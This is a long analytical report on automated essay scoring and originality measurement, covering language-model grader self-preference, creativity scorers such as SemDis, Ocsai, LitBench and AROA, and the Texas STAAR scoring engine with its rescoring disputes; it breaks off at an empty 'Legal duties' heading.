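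These feature-based scorers marked machine text down, whereas e-rater marked it too high. However, Bevilacqua and colleagues compared machine and human essays of equal length, while ETS compared two graders' marks for the same essays. The scorers also differ in that e-rater measures errors and organization, while the other systems relied heavily on the categories of words in an essay. Knowing that a scorer is feature-based is therefore not enough to predict how it will score machine-written text.

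### Typical text, a model's own style, or a better fit to the rubric

GPT-4.1 may have given its own essays full marks because it gives higher scores to typical text or to its own style, or because its essays met the rubric better than the students' did.

A better fit with the rubric probably explains part of the result, since the writer had the rubric. People can also prefer machine-written essays when a rubric rewards what models do well, as the readers in the Korean study did. ETS's raters considered most of GPT-4o's essays strong, but few outstanding. But a better fit might not account for 19 perfect marks out of 20, because GPT-4.1 also gave the students lenient marks.

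*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality, and that the preference was stronger in larger models. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models rated their own feedback on student work higher than human experts rated it, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than the experts did. Neither comparison shows whether models prefer their own writing in particular or machine writing in general.

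To separate them, several models have to judge one another's text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between each machine-written description and a human one. Żatuchin fitted the equation

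$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the human text. The term $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the general appeal of that writer's text, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning toward machine text. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra preference for its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. With five writers and five judges, $\gamma$ works out as the average of the five cases of self-judgment minus the average of the other 20. For products, that was 0.788 − 0.775, or 0.013.

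Across all three kinds of description, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin estimates that the design had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points. The models' general preference for machine text was far larger. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculations use public data. The texts were short descriptions rather than essays, and none of the models was GPT-4.1. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that models favored text by related models by 3 to 12 points, or that self-preference varied widely. In one test of 20 judges on texts of equal quality, eight favored their own writing and nine marked it down. A small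 preference for its own style could therefore have helped GPT-4.1's essays, but is unlikely to be the main reason for their marks.

If models favor predictable writing, as Wataoka and colleagues found for chatbot replies, that could also explain why different models favor machine-written text. ETS's machine-written essays were more predictable than the human ones, as measured with GPT-2, an early language model. But models may also favor other common features of machine-written text, such as a formal tone or a complete list of points. E-rater's high marks can be explained without predictability. The 2006 version counted some rare word pairs as grammar errors, which could favor predictable writing, but GPT-4o's essays scored only slightly better than the human ones on grammar.

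The Estonian researchers could narrow down the explanations with the 20 essays they already have. If examiners who did not know the source also gave the essays close to 27, the essays did fit the rubric. If other companies' models gave them clearly lower marks, after allowing for how strictly each model marks students, GPT-4.1 probably gave higher marks for its own style. To test whether it also gives higher marks for typical text, the researchers would need new essays that met every line of the rubric in an unusual way.

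## Systems built to score originality

Most automated essay graders are trained on marks for general quality or follow a rubric that barely covers new ideas. Psychologists who study creativity have built systems that score originality itself. Most of these score answers of a few words or very short stories, but two recent methods score whole essays by comparing them with other essays.

### Semantic distance

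In the alternate uses task, a common test of creative thinking, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a box. Human raters usually score each answer from 1 to 5. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, describe a program that scores the answers by semantic distance instead. It represents the object and the answer as vectors, much as latent semantic analysis does, and calculates

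$$\text{distance} = 1-\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63. Essay scorers based on latent semantic analysis use the same cosine for the opposite purpose, since they reward an essay for being close to good ones.

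For single answers, semantic distance has correlated with human ratings at only 0.20. When researchers average each person's answers, the correlation can be much higher, such as 0.55 in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*. Beaty and Johnson reported 0.91 for 171 adults. This was the correlation between what four raters had in common and what five versions of semantic distance had in common, after statistical modeling had removed most of the noise. For the same object, the correlation between a single rater and a single version ranged from 0.21 to 0.57.

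The result also depends on how the program combines the vectors of an answer's words. When Beaty and Johnson added them, longer answers came out closer to the object, although raters considered longer answers more creative, and the modeled correlation with human ratings was −0.37. Multiplying the vectors number by number made longer answers come out further away and produced the correlation of 0.91.

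A semantically distant answer may be a bad one. Beaty and Johnson cite an experiment in which people gave common, creative or random responses on request, and the random ones had the greatest semantic distance.

### Scorers trained on creativity ratings

In 2023, Peter Organisciak and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 27,217 answers to the alternate uses task and their human ratings. Scores from the resulting system, Ocsai, correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of new answers, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. Its developers now recommend it over semantic distance for most uses, according to Open Scoring's *Semantic Scoring*.

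Training also works for short stories. In *Automated assessment of creativity in multilingual narratives*, Luchini, Moosa and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict originality ratings of five-sentence stories in 11 languages, each written to include three given words. For English, they trained RoBERTa on 598 stories and tested it on others, including stories written for a set of three words that was not in the training data. They compared its scores with word count and with a version of semantic distance that averages the distances between all the words in a story.

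| Measure | Correlation with ratings, familiar words | Correlation with ratings, new words |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Word count | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Trained model | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The trained model clearly detected more than length, and it did almost as well on the new words. This is encouraging for essay scoring, where scorers often do worse on new tasks. But the stories averaged about 70 words, and the writers knew they were supposed to be creative. A student taking an exam has other aims, and an original argument may depend on reasoning spread over several pages.

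A trained scorer can also overrate an idea's originality because the idea is detailed. Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, 1,265 from psychology students and the rest from GPT-4o. Two trained people, two trained automated scorers (Ocsai and a multilingual system called CLAUS) and GPT-4o itself rated the answers. The people rated GPT-4o's ideas between those of the more creative and less creative halves of the students. All three automated raters rated GPT-4o's ideas above those of both halves.

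GPT-4o tends to elaborate its ideas. One such answer from an earlier study proposed turning a shoe into a portable Zen garden, then described the sand, the pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. When Domanti and colleagues cut every answer down to its core idea, the more creative students moved ahead of GPT-4o on all three automated ratings, though only marginally on Ocsai's. GPT-4o's average rating of its own ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06, while its rating of the more creative students' ideas fell only from 3.07 to 2.78. Ocsai's average rating of GPT-4o's ideas fell by just 0.10, so elaboration inflated Ocsai's ratings much less than those from GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task.

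In this study, 94% of the human ratings were a 2, so they are a crude standard for comparison. That helps explain why Ocsai's scores correlated with them at only 0.28, or 0.59 for the students' answers alone. Nobody rated the shortened answers by hand, so the study does not show whether people would also have rated them differently. People may well have a similar weakness. Dumas, Acar and colleagues found in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* that trained judges disagreed more about elaborate answers, and these scorers learn from such judgments.

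### Readers' preferences between stories

A much larger source of human judgments is a Reddit forum where people post stories based on suggested premises and readers vote for the ones they like. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. In each pair, the preferred story had clearly more votes even though it was posted later, which gave readers less time to vote for it. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred.

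Their simplest trained judge gives each story a score $s$. The probability that readers prefer story A to story B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the model to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible. The best version, built on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs. The best of ten off-the-shelf models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, agreed on 73%, and GPT-4.1 on 70%. Training another kind of judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its agreement to 72%.

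Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losers. Training a judge on these votes therefore encourages it to reward surprise, which training a scorer on a typical examination rubric does not. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the votes also reflect the forum's tastes and an author's reputation.

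The trained judge was much less useful for identifying good machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the judge chose the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred the story it chose as best only 56.4% of the time. On five other collections, mostly of edited or machine-written text, it agreed with the recorded preferences 67% of the time on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. A school could not assume that a judge of Reddit fiction would correctly identify an original essay about the Electoral College.

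### Finding creative essays by their position

Representation-to-Creativity, a scorer built by Kim and colleagues, starts from a whole collection of essays instead of judging one or two texts at a time. It represents each essay as a vector, compresses each vector to two numbers, and sorts the essays into five clusters. It treats the largest cluster as conventional and finds the two clusters furthest from it. It labels the more spread-out of these two as creative, because Kim and colleagues assumed that creative essays differ from one another while uncreative ones share the same stock words.

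The method then gives conventional essays a 3, creative ones a 4 or 5, and uncreative ones a 1 or 2, depending on how close they are to the center of their cluster. Models such as BERT learn from these marks, so no human has to mark the training essays.

Across all 5,048 essays, Kim and colleagues' human creativity marks averaged 1.55 in the uncreative cluster, 3.08 in the conventional one and 3.57 in the creative one. The method therefore separated weak essays from ordinary ones much better than it separated creative essays from ordinary ones. The human marks also covered logic, cohesion and accurate wording, so the uncreative cluster may largely consist of bad essays.

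The reported results are far better than the clusters would suggest. Average kappa across six models rose from 0.766 with training on human marks to 0.895 with training on the method's marks. On the ASAP essays, the models classified essays as creative or not with an average accuracy of 99.5%. Training on 4s and 5s for a cluster that people gave an average of about 3.6 seems unlikely to produce nearly perfect agreement with those people. If the test essays instead carried the method's own marks, the results would show only that a model can learn to reproduce the clusters.

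The clusters in the combined collection also mixed essays from 11 tasks, so an essay could be far from the largest cluster because it was about a different subject, regardless of how creative it was. Grouping essays by task, as Kim and colleagues did for the ASAP essays, avoids this problem.

### Measuring the rarity of an argument

The most detailed attempt to score originality in essays is AROA, the method in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, February 2026). First, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, divides an essay into claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals. A second model then turns each of these into a vector of 768 numbers.

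For every claim $c$, the program finds the five most similar claims in the collection and calculates

$$\text{rarity}(c)=1-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos(\mathbf{v}_c,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the claim's vector and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are those of its five nearest neighbors. If the five cosines average 0.83, the claim's rarity is 0.17. The essay's claim rarity is the average over its claims, and the program scores evidence in the same way.

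The third component, structural rarity, measures how unusual the essay is in its combination of structural features, such as the number of claims and the number of reasons per claim. The fourth, "cognitive depth," adds up the number of counterarguments with a rebuttal, the share of counterarguments with a rebuttal, and a value from 1 to 3 for the levels of support. The program puts the four components on a common scale and averages them.

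It then multiplies this average by a quality score, $Q$, so that an unusual but illogical essay does not score well. GPT-4.1-mini rates the essay's coherence and logic each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and $Q$ is the average of the two ratings.

Inoshita and colleagues applied AROA to 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the Electoral College, the same essays they used in their rewriting experiment. They also applied it to 1,000 essays on those topics written by language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

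| Measure | Student essays | Machine essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claim rarity | 0.170 (0.076) | 0.037 (0.025) |
| Evidence rarity | 0.092 (0.042) | 0.048 (0.014) |
| Structural rarity | 4.99 (0.96) | 4.80 (0.89) |
| Cognitive depth | 5.09 (2.16) | 5.16 (2.34) |
| Quality, $Q$ | 0.609 (0.141) | 0.998 (0.021) |
| Final score | −0.015 (0.345) | −0.001 (0.534) |

The machine essays matched the students' essays in structure and depth, but their claims were far more alike. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) similarly found that language models' answers to the alternate uses task are more similar to one another than people's are. Duplicates are unlikely to explain the difference, because machine essays that were too similar had been removed. But some of the rarity of the students' claims could come from awkward or misspelled wording, which can change a claim's vector without changing its meaning.

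Inoshita and colleagues take the almost equal final scores of the two groups as evidence that AROA does not simply detect machine writing, but the scores seem to be almost equal because of how they scaled the components. They give the component scores of one student essay, whose published final score is 1.41. Scaling its components against the student essays alone gives a final score of 1.40, while scaling them against all the essays gives 1.59. The program therefore appears to have set each group's average to zero before multiplying by $Q$, which left almost no room for the groups to differ. On a shared scale, the student essays would have averaged about 0.2 and the machine essays about −0.4.

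### Is there a trade-off between quality and originality?

The paper's main finding is a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity. Inoshita and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which familiar claims make it easier to write a coherent essay, so grading for quality undervalues original thinking. If this were true of students, it would be a serious problem for every essay grader, human or machine.

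However, the correlation could come almost entirely from the difference between students and machines. The machine essays have nearly perfect quality scores and very common claims, so pooling them with the student essays would produce a strong negative correlation even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group.

The averages and standard deviations in the table are enough to estimate the size of this effect. The calculation is an independent check and does not appear in the paper. Students wrote 57.9% of the essays and machines 42.1%, and the product of these shares is 0.244. The covariance that comes from the difference between the groups is

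$$0.244\times(0.609-0.998)\times(0.170-0.037)=-0.0126$$

The variance of each measure in the pooled essays is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{quality: }& 0.579(0.141^2)+0.421(0.021^2)+0.244(0.389^2)=0.0486\\ \text{claim rarity: }& 0.579(0.076^2)+0.421(0.025^2)+0.244(0.133^2)=0.0079\end{aligned}$$

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

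$$r=\frac{-0.0126}{\sqrt{0.0486\times0.0079}}\approx-0.64$$

The group difference alone therefore accounts for −0.64 of the reported −0.67. The rest amounts to a covariance of about −0.00053. If all of it comes from the student essays, the correlation among them is

$$\frac{-0.00053}{0.579\times0.141\times0.076}\approx-0.09$$

The estimate assumes that Inoshita and colleagues pooled the essays and that quality and rarity were uncorrelated among the machine essays. The second assumption has little effect on the estimate, because the machine essays vary so little in quality score. Even a perfect correlation between their quality and rarity would move the students' figure only to −0.05 or −0.12.

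The first assumption is essential, because a correlation of −0.67 among the students alone would be a real trade-off. Other figures in the paper suggest that the assumption is correct. The same calculation gives a correlation of −0.48 between quality and evidence rarity, close to the paper's −0.50, and −0.09 between quality and structural rarity, close to the paper's −0.10.

The students' average final score provides another check. If each component averages zero among the students, their average final score depends only on how the components correlate with quality. If the paper's correlations applied to students alone, that average would be −0.048. The weaker correlations left after allowing for pooling give −0.015, which matches the published figure.

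At least by GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, students were nearly as likely to make a rare claim in a well-argued essay as in a poorly argued one. Noise in those ratings could hide a modest trade-off. When Inoshita and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average correlation between the three models' scores was only 0.25 for quality and 0.48 for claim rarity. Treating these figures as reliabilities and correcting for them would strengthen the students' correlation from −0.09 to about −0.25, still far from −0.67.

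### What a rarity score can miss

Inoshita and colleagues have not compared AROA's scores with experts' judgments of originality, so nobody knows whether readers would find its highest-ranked essays original. The high-scoring student essay in the paper argues that a city without cars is less stressful and gives people more exercise, then considers what happens when it rains. These points go beyond the environment, but many readers would call them sensible and not especially new.

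A claim can also be rare because it is wrong. The quality score depends on whether the parts of an essay support or contradict one another, not on whether the evidence is true or the claim answers the question. A student who misread the source and argued consistently from the mistake could therefore do well.

The formula uses only five neighbors, so if six students make the same unusual claim in nearly the same words, each claim has five close neighbors and scores about as low as one that hundreds of students make. Neighbors can also come from the same essay, so a student who kept restating an original thesis could make it look common.

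Multiplying the originality score by quality works as intended only for essays with above-average originality. An essay with an originality score of −1.2 keeps that score if its quality is perfect, but rises to −0.3 if its quality is 0.25. A completely illogical essay gets zero, which is about the average.

Rarity scores need a large collection of essays to be stable. With samples of 30 to 50 essays, about the size of a class, structural rarity rankings correlated at only about 0.5 with those from the full collection. The correlation passed 0.8 at around 300 essays and 0.9 at around 700. Inoshita and colleagues tested only structural rarity because they considered it the component most sensitive to sample size. They recommend using AROA in small classes for feedback rather than for ranking students.

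The final scores from the three models had an average correlation of 0.47, similar to the lower estimates for two human graders. More essays would not solve this disagreement, so a student's rank could depend a good deal on which model the school used.

Students who knew the method could also tailor their essays to it. Each additional counterargument with a rebuttal adds a point to cognitive depth, even if the objection is weak. Adding five would raise the final score of an essay of average quality by about 0.35, or one standard deviation among the students, even if the other components stayed the same. A student could also ask a language model for claims that few people would make. If many students did this and the model gave them similar suggestions, those claims would soon stop being rare. But if only one student did it, that student would get credit for the model's idea.

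## Automated scoring in state examinations and classrooms

Inoshita and colleagues' rarity score is a research tool, while the software that marks essays in public examinations predicts the marks a human would give. Texas is a good place to study this software because the state has published detailed statistics on its scoring engine and schools have challenged thousands of the marks.

Students in Texas take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from third grade into high school. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many questions that require written answers, and in December 2023 the state began using an automated engine to mark most of the written answers. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the engine was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had marked in two rounds. People also read about a quarter of the answers, and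 their marks replace the engine's.

### How the Texas engine marks an essay

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million reading and writing answers, 3.2 million of them essays. Each reader gives an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The state adds two readers' marks, so the maximum is 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions.

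The rubric itself favors conventional structure. An essay with a controlling idea can get a 0 for ideas if it has no introduction or conclusion and little development or organization, and a 0 for ideas automatically means a 0 for conventions. Human readers give a special code to answers that are not in prose. The engine's developers removed essays with such codes before training it, so the training data contained no poems.

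The engine, built by the company Cambium Assessment, uses measures of grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features that represent an answer's meaning. For each essay, one model predicts the first reader's mark and another predicts the second reader's. If $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the probabilities that the models give to the marks $a$ and $b$, the probability of a total of $s$ is

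$$P(s)=\sum_{a+b=s}p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$$

and the engine awards the most probable total. Suppose both models give an unusual essay a 45% chance of a 1 for ideas, a 10% chance of a 2 and a 45% chance of a 3. A total of 4 then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.415, while totals of 2 and 6 have about 0.20 each. The engine gives the essay a 4, the equivalent of two 2s, although both models consider a 2 the least likely of the three marks. That would be right if one reader loved the essay and the other disliked it. It would be wrong if the essay were simply very good or very bad and the models could not tell which.

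A few days after the spring 2024 tests closed, Cambium retrained the engine on that year's answers. For each essay task, it used between 2,515 and 8,144 human-marked essays for training and checking, mostly ones on which the two readers had agreed. The engine therefore learned relatively little from essays that divided readers, which were probably more likely to be unconventional.

### Which essays go to a human reader

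The safeguard that matters most for original writing is the set of rules that send essays to people. The state's own description, the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), gives the purpose as ensuring that unusual or borderline answers get fair and accurate marks. In spring 2024, the rules worked out as follows for essays:

| Reason for human marking | Essays | Share of all essays |
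|---|---|---|
| Random check | 291,526 | 9.0% |
| Unusual wording or an unusual pattern of marks | 118,963 | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 531,613 | 16.5% |
| Total | 942,102 | 29.2% |

Another 10% or so of essays got a 0 without a human reading them. Most of these had fewer than nine words or were largely copied from the test. Essays written mainly in Spanish also got an automatic 0, although people mark all the answers on the separate Spanish version of the tests.

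The rule for unusual wording measures how much of an essay consists of words that appeared in the training essays. It mostly catches nonsense. The final version of the engine flagged 5,592 essays under this rule, and expert readers gave 97 to 100% of them a 0 for ideas, depending on the grade. The Texas Education Agency report suggests that people might not need to read such essays in future. An original argument in ordinary English would rarely trigger the rule. The training essays might not include "Manila" from the story about the grandmother, but they would probably include "stamp" and "kitchen".

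A related rule flags essays that the two models marked more than a point apart, and very short essays with surprisingly high marks. The final version flagged 29,689 essays. Experts gave them marks from 0 to 6 for ideas, so human reading made a real difference here.

Most of the human marking outside the random check came from the low-confidence rule. Another statistical model estimates the chance that the engine's mark matches a human's, and the tenth of essays with the lowest estimates go to people. The share in the table is higher because either version of the engine, before or after retraining, could flag an essay. The essay with a 45% chance of a 1 and a 45% chance of a 3 would probably be sent to a person. But many low-confidence essays are ordinary ones on the border between two marks. Human readers also found them difficult, giving identical marks 12 percentage points less often than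 on the random sample.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, this rule caught fewer than 40% of the large disagreements between engine and human marks for ideas. In the random sample, the two marks were at least two points apart on 9.7% of essays. Among low-confidence essays, the figure was 17.4%. Low-confidence essays made up about 21% of those that reached this stage, so they account for about 3.7 of the 9.7 percentage points. About 7 or 8% of the essays without a flag also had a disagreement this large.

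A large disagreement is not necessarily the engine's mistake. The average kappa between two individual readers was 0.77 for ideas. By the formula used for the ASAP marks, the kappa between two pairs of readers would be about 0.87. The engine's average kappa with a pair of readers was 0.88, so it agreed with them about as well as another pair would have. The engine also did about equally well for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and white students, for poorer students, and for students still learning English.

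Nobody has labeled which essays are original, so none of this shows how the engine treats them. Chris Rozunick, who directs test development at the agency, told The Texas Tribune that the system "does not penalize students who answer differently". The rules for when a person reads an essay only partly support that claim, because they depend on the engine's uncertainty. If an unconventional essay looked like an ordinary weak one on every feature the engine measures, it could get a low mark with high confidence.

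The state could test the claim with data it already has. The random sample contains more than 287,000 essays marked independently by the engine and by human readers. A panel could rate a few thousand of them for originality without seeing the marks, and researchers could check whether the engine gave the most original ones lower marks than the readers did. This would not show whether the readers had also undervalued those essays.

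### What happened when schools asked for new marks

If a family or school district disputes a mark, the district can ask for a person to mark the answer again. Requests to re-mark reading tests have risen steeply, according to Menchaca (2026) in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*.

| Spring tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | | |
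| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

(The 2025 figures for raised scores come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), published before the state had finished its review.)

The increase in requests is weak evidence that the marking got worse. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes it to press coverage and to superintendents telling one another about the process. A few districts made a large share of the requests. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported 4,370 requests from Arlington. If all of these were for reading tests, the two districts accounted for about 45% of the state's total.

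A rescoring request costs $50 unless the score goes up, so districts have a reason to pick students whose marks look too low. Because the tests they pick are not a random sample, the share of requests that raise a score is a poor estimate of how often the engine is wrong across the state. Requests tripled in 2026 while raised scores only doubled, which is what would happen if districts had already submitted the most promising cases and were now submitting weaker ones.

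The Dallas Morning News reported in 2025 that the Texas Education Agency did not allow a review to lower a student's score. The rule probably still applied in 2026. Under *Reporting Events*, the agency's guide for test coordinators, districts pay the fee if a request does not produce "an improved score". The guide does not mention the possibility of a lower score, though it does not rule one out.

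Under a rule like this, ordinary inconsistency is enough to raise many scores. In the 2024 random sample, the human mark for ideas differed from the engine's on about 46% of essays. The two sets of marks had nearly the same average, so the human mark must have been higher on roughly half of those. If a district had sent in essays at random, the mark for ideas would therefore have risen on a little over a fifth of them, while essays with lower human marks would have kept their original marks. A similar share of requests, 21%, succeeded in 2026. This comparison is loose, because the engine may have changed since 2024 and some requests concerned short answers, but it shows that the overall success rate can be explained without a biased engine.

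Human readers had given 42% of the scores that reviewers raised in 2026, and the engine had given the rest. Human readers marked only about 28% of reading and writing answers in 2024, so their marks may have been overrepresented among the raised scores. This would not show that they are less accurate than the engine, because the answers they mark include difficult, borderline ones, on which another reader is especially likely to disagree. A fair comparison would require the number of review requests for each kind of mark, and answers of equal difficulty for the engine and the human readers.

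Rescoring changed the marks on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This is little reassurance, because no one requested rescoring for about 98% of the 3.2 million students who took the tests, and the wrong marks among them remain uncounted.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by inconsistency. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% went up by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Statewide, reviewers raised about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. The rubric could account for the size of some jumps, because an essay that had a 0 gains four points if two readers each give it a 1 for ideas and a 1 for conventions. But the high share of raised scores suggests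 that something specific went wrong with the marking of that task, whether by the engine or by people. Penalizing originality is an unlikely cause, since a very large share of the Dallas essays would have had to be original.

In 2026, the teachers' association ATPE reported in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* that no third-grader had received full marks for the essay. If that is right, the scoring engine cannot be solely responsible, because people also mark a random sample of the essays and they gave none of them full marks either.

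A group of districts had sued the state over its use of the engine, partly because so many students were getting zeros. Texas AFT's *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be* reports that about eight in ten written answers on the fall 2023 English II test got a 0, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people marked all of them. The agency's explanation was that most students who take the fall test are retaking it after a low score. This is plausible, but The Texas Tribune found a possible exception in Lewisville, where some students take the test for the first time in December and the superintendent also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros.

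The court ruled for the state in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that a changed score shows that the engine and a human reader disagreed, but not which was right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than to the scoring. Brister's reasoning applies equally to original essays. Even if reviewers had counted them separately, a raised score would show that one reader scored the essay higher than the engine did, and another reader might have given it the same score as the engine.

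No such count exists, so the record cannot show whether the students who gained had written unusual essays, or whether unusual essays were more likely to gain than conventional ones.

The new marks still mattered to students. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing the English test to passing it, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. The principal doubted that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would have risked the $50 themselves. CBS News Texas reported in *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* that the state raised the letter grades of six Arlington schools after appeals, and that 38 others gained points without changing grade.

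A separate review in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students extra credit on the reading tests. The Texas Tribune reported that it covered very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, which the engine had not marked, so the extra credit did not correct the engine's scores. The agency gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first".

### Cost, speed and two contrasting cases

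Texas uses the engine mainly because it is cheaper and faster. The agency says that marking every answer by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay the results. In May 2026, The Austin Chronicle reported that the state had hired about 15,000 people in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. Another official had earlier said the number fell from about 6,000 to under 2,000. The counts conflict, but both show a cut of about two-thirds.

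Some of the cost has moved to districts whose schools ask for marks to be checked. If the districts paid $50 for each of the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026, they spent about $2.6 million, much less than the saving.

The saving also makes essays affordable. The agency introduced the engine after the redesign replaced many multiple-choice questions with written answers. Even if a machine marks an essay imperfectly, the essay gives students more room for their own ideas than a multiple-choice question. But if the alternative is a human reading the same essay, the only reasons to use the engine are that it is cheaper and faster.

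Australia, by contrast, decided against automated marking for the writing section of its national school tests. Its testing authority had planned to use it after research in which several commercial systems agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another. Teachers' unions objected, and *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* criticized the research. By early 2018, education ministers had abandoned the plan. This removed one possible source of pressure toward conventional writing, but students still write for a fixed set of marking criteria, which may be another.

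Automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays on the Massachusetts state tests in 2025. The errors came to light because a teacher in Lowell noticed that some marks did not fit what the students had written, and the state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays. Errors like these are easy to recognize once somebody compares the mark with the essay. A teacher would find it much harder to notice if an engine took one point off unconventional essays, since any single case would look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

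### Whether teachers and students write for the grader

A grader that never marked an original essay unfairly could still discourage original writing if teachers believed it rewarded formulas. This fear predates the Texas engine. *Interested Complicities*, McAllister and White's history of computer-assisted assessment, published in the first decade of this century, reports that some people welcomed the software while others saw it as a crutch that would make writing more uniform.

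Texas educators expressed similar fears when the engine was introduced. A spokesperson for the San Antonio school district told the San Antonio Report that the engine might look for particular phrases and "formulaic construction", and that if it did, teachers might feel pressure to teach formulaic writing. Kevin Brown, who directs an association of school administrators, worried that computers would be worse than people at rewarding voice and originality. Tony Perez, a writing specialist in a neighboring district, told teachers that good instruction was still good instruction and wanted them to keep teaching as they had been.

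There are also a few reports of what schools have done. Brownsville's school district added tools with automated scoring to its test preparation to make students comfortable with it. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that some teachers use AI to mark practice essays, and that she thought she had done so once, to show students feedback from the kind of evaluator they would face. If she used a chatbot, her students were practicing for a different grader from the state's. A prompted language model can score slang or elaborate wording quite differently from an engine that Texas trained on its own students' essays.

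These reports show that some classrooms use automated scoring, but they do not measure whether students now write differently. A teacher who uses such a tool could be encouraging formulaic writing or showing students how little the tool detects.

Formulaic writing also has causes unrelated to machines. The Brooklyn College students who used the same connecting words in the same order were writing for human readers in the early 1980s. Humphrey and colleagues blamed standardized testing in general for teachers' focus on grammar and spelling. In June 2026, Laura Henry, an English teacher in the Houston area, made a similar complaint about the Texas tests in ABC13's *TEA releases latest round of scores showing mixed results in Houston area*. She said students write evidence-based essays for the test and miss other kinds of writing and the practice of rewriting. They would still miss these if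 human readers replaced the scoring engine.

A former grader for the state remembered that about 15 years ago a student could get full marks for a fantasy story. He feared that the engine would now score "flowery" writing too low. But the kind of essay the test requires has changed as well as the grader, so a student who answered a question about a reading passage with a fantasy story today might get a low mark from a person too.

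Researchers could try to separate these causes in Texas, where people still mark all the Spanish tests and the engine marks most of the English answers. They could measure how similar the essays on each test were to one another in structure and wording, before December 2023 and since. If teachers and students were adapting to the engine, similarity should have risen more among the English essays than among the Spanish ones. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two groups of students differ and many schools teach both, but it would show more than asking people what they expect.

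### Legal duties

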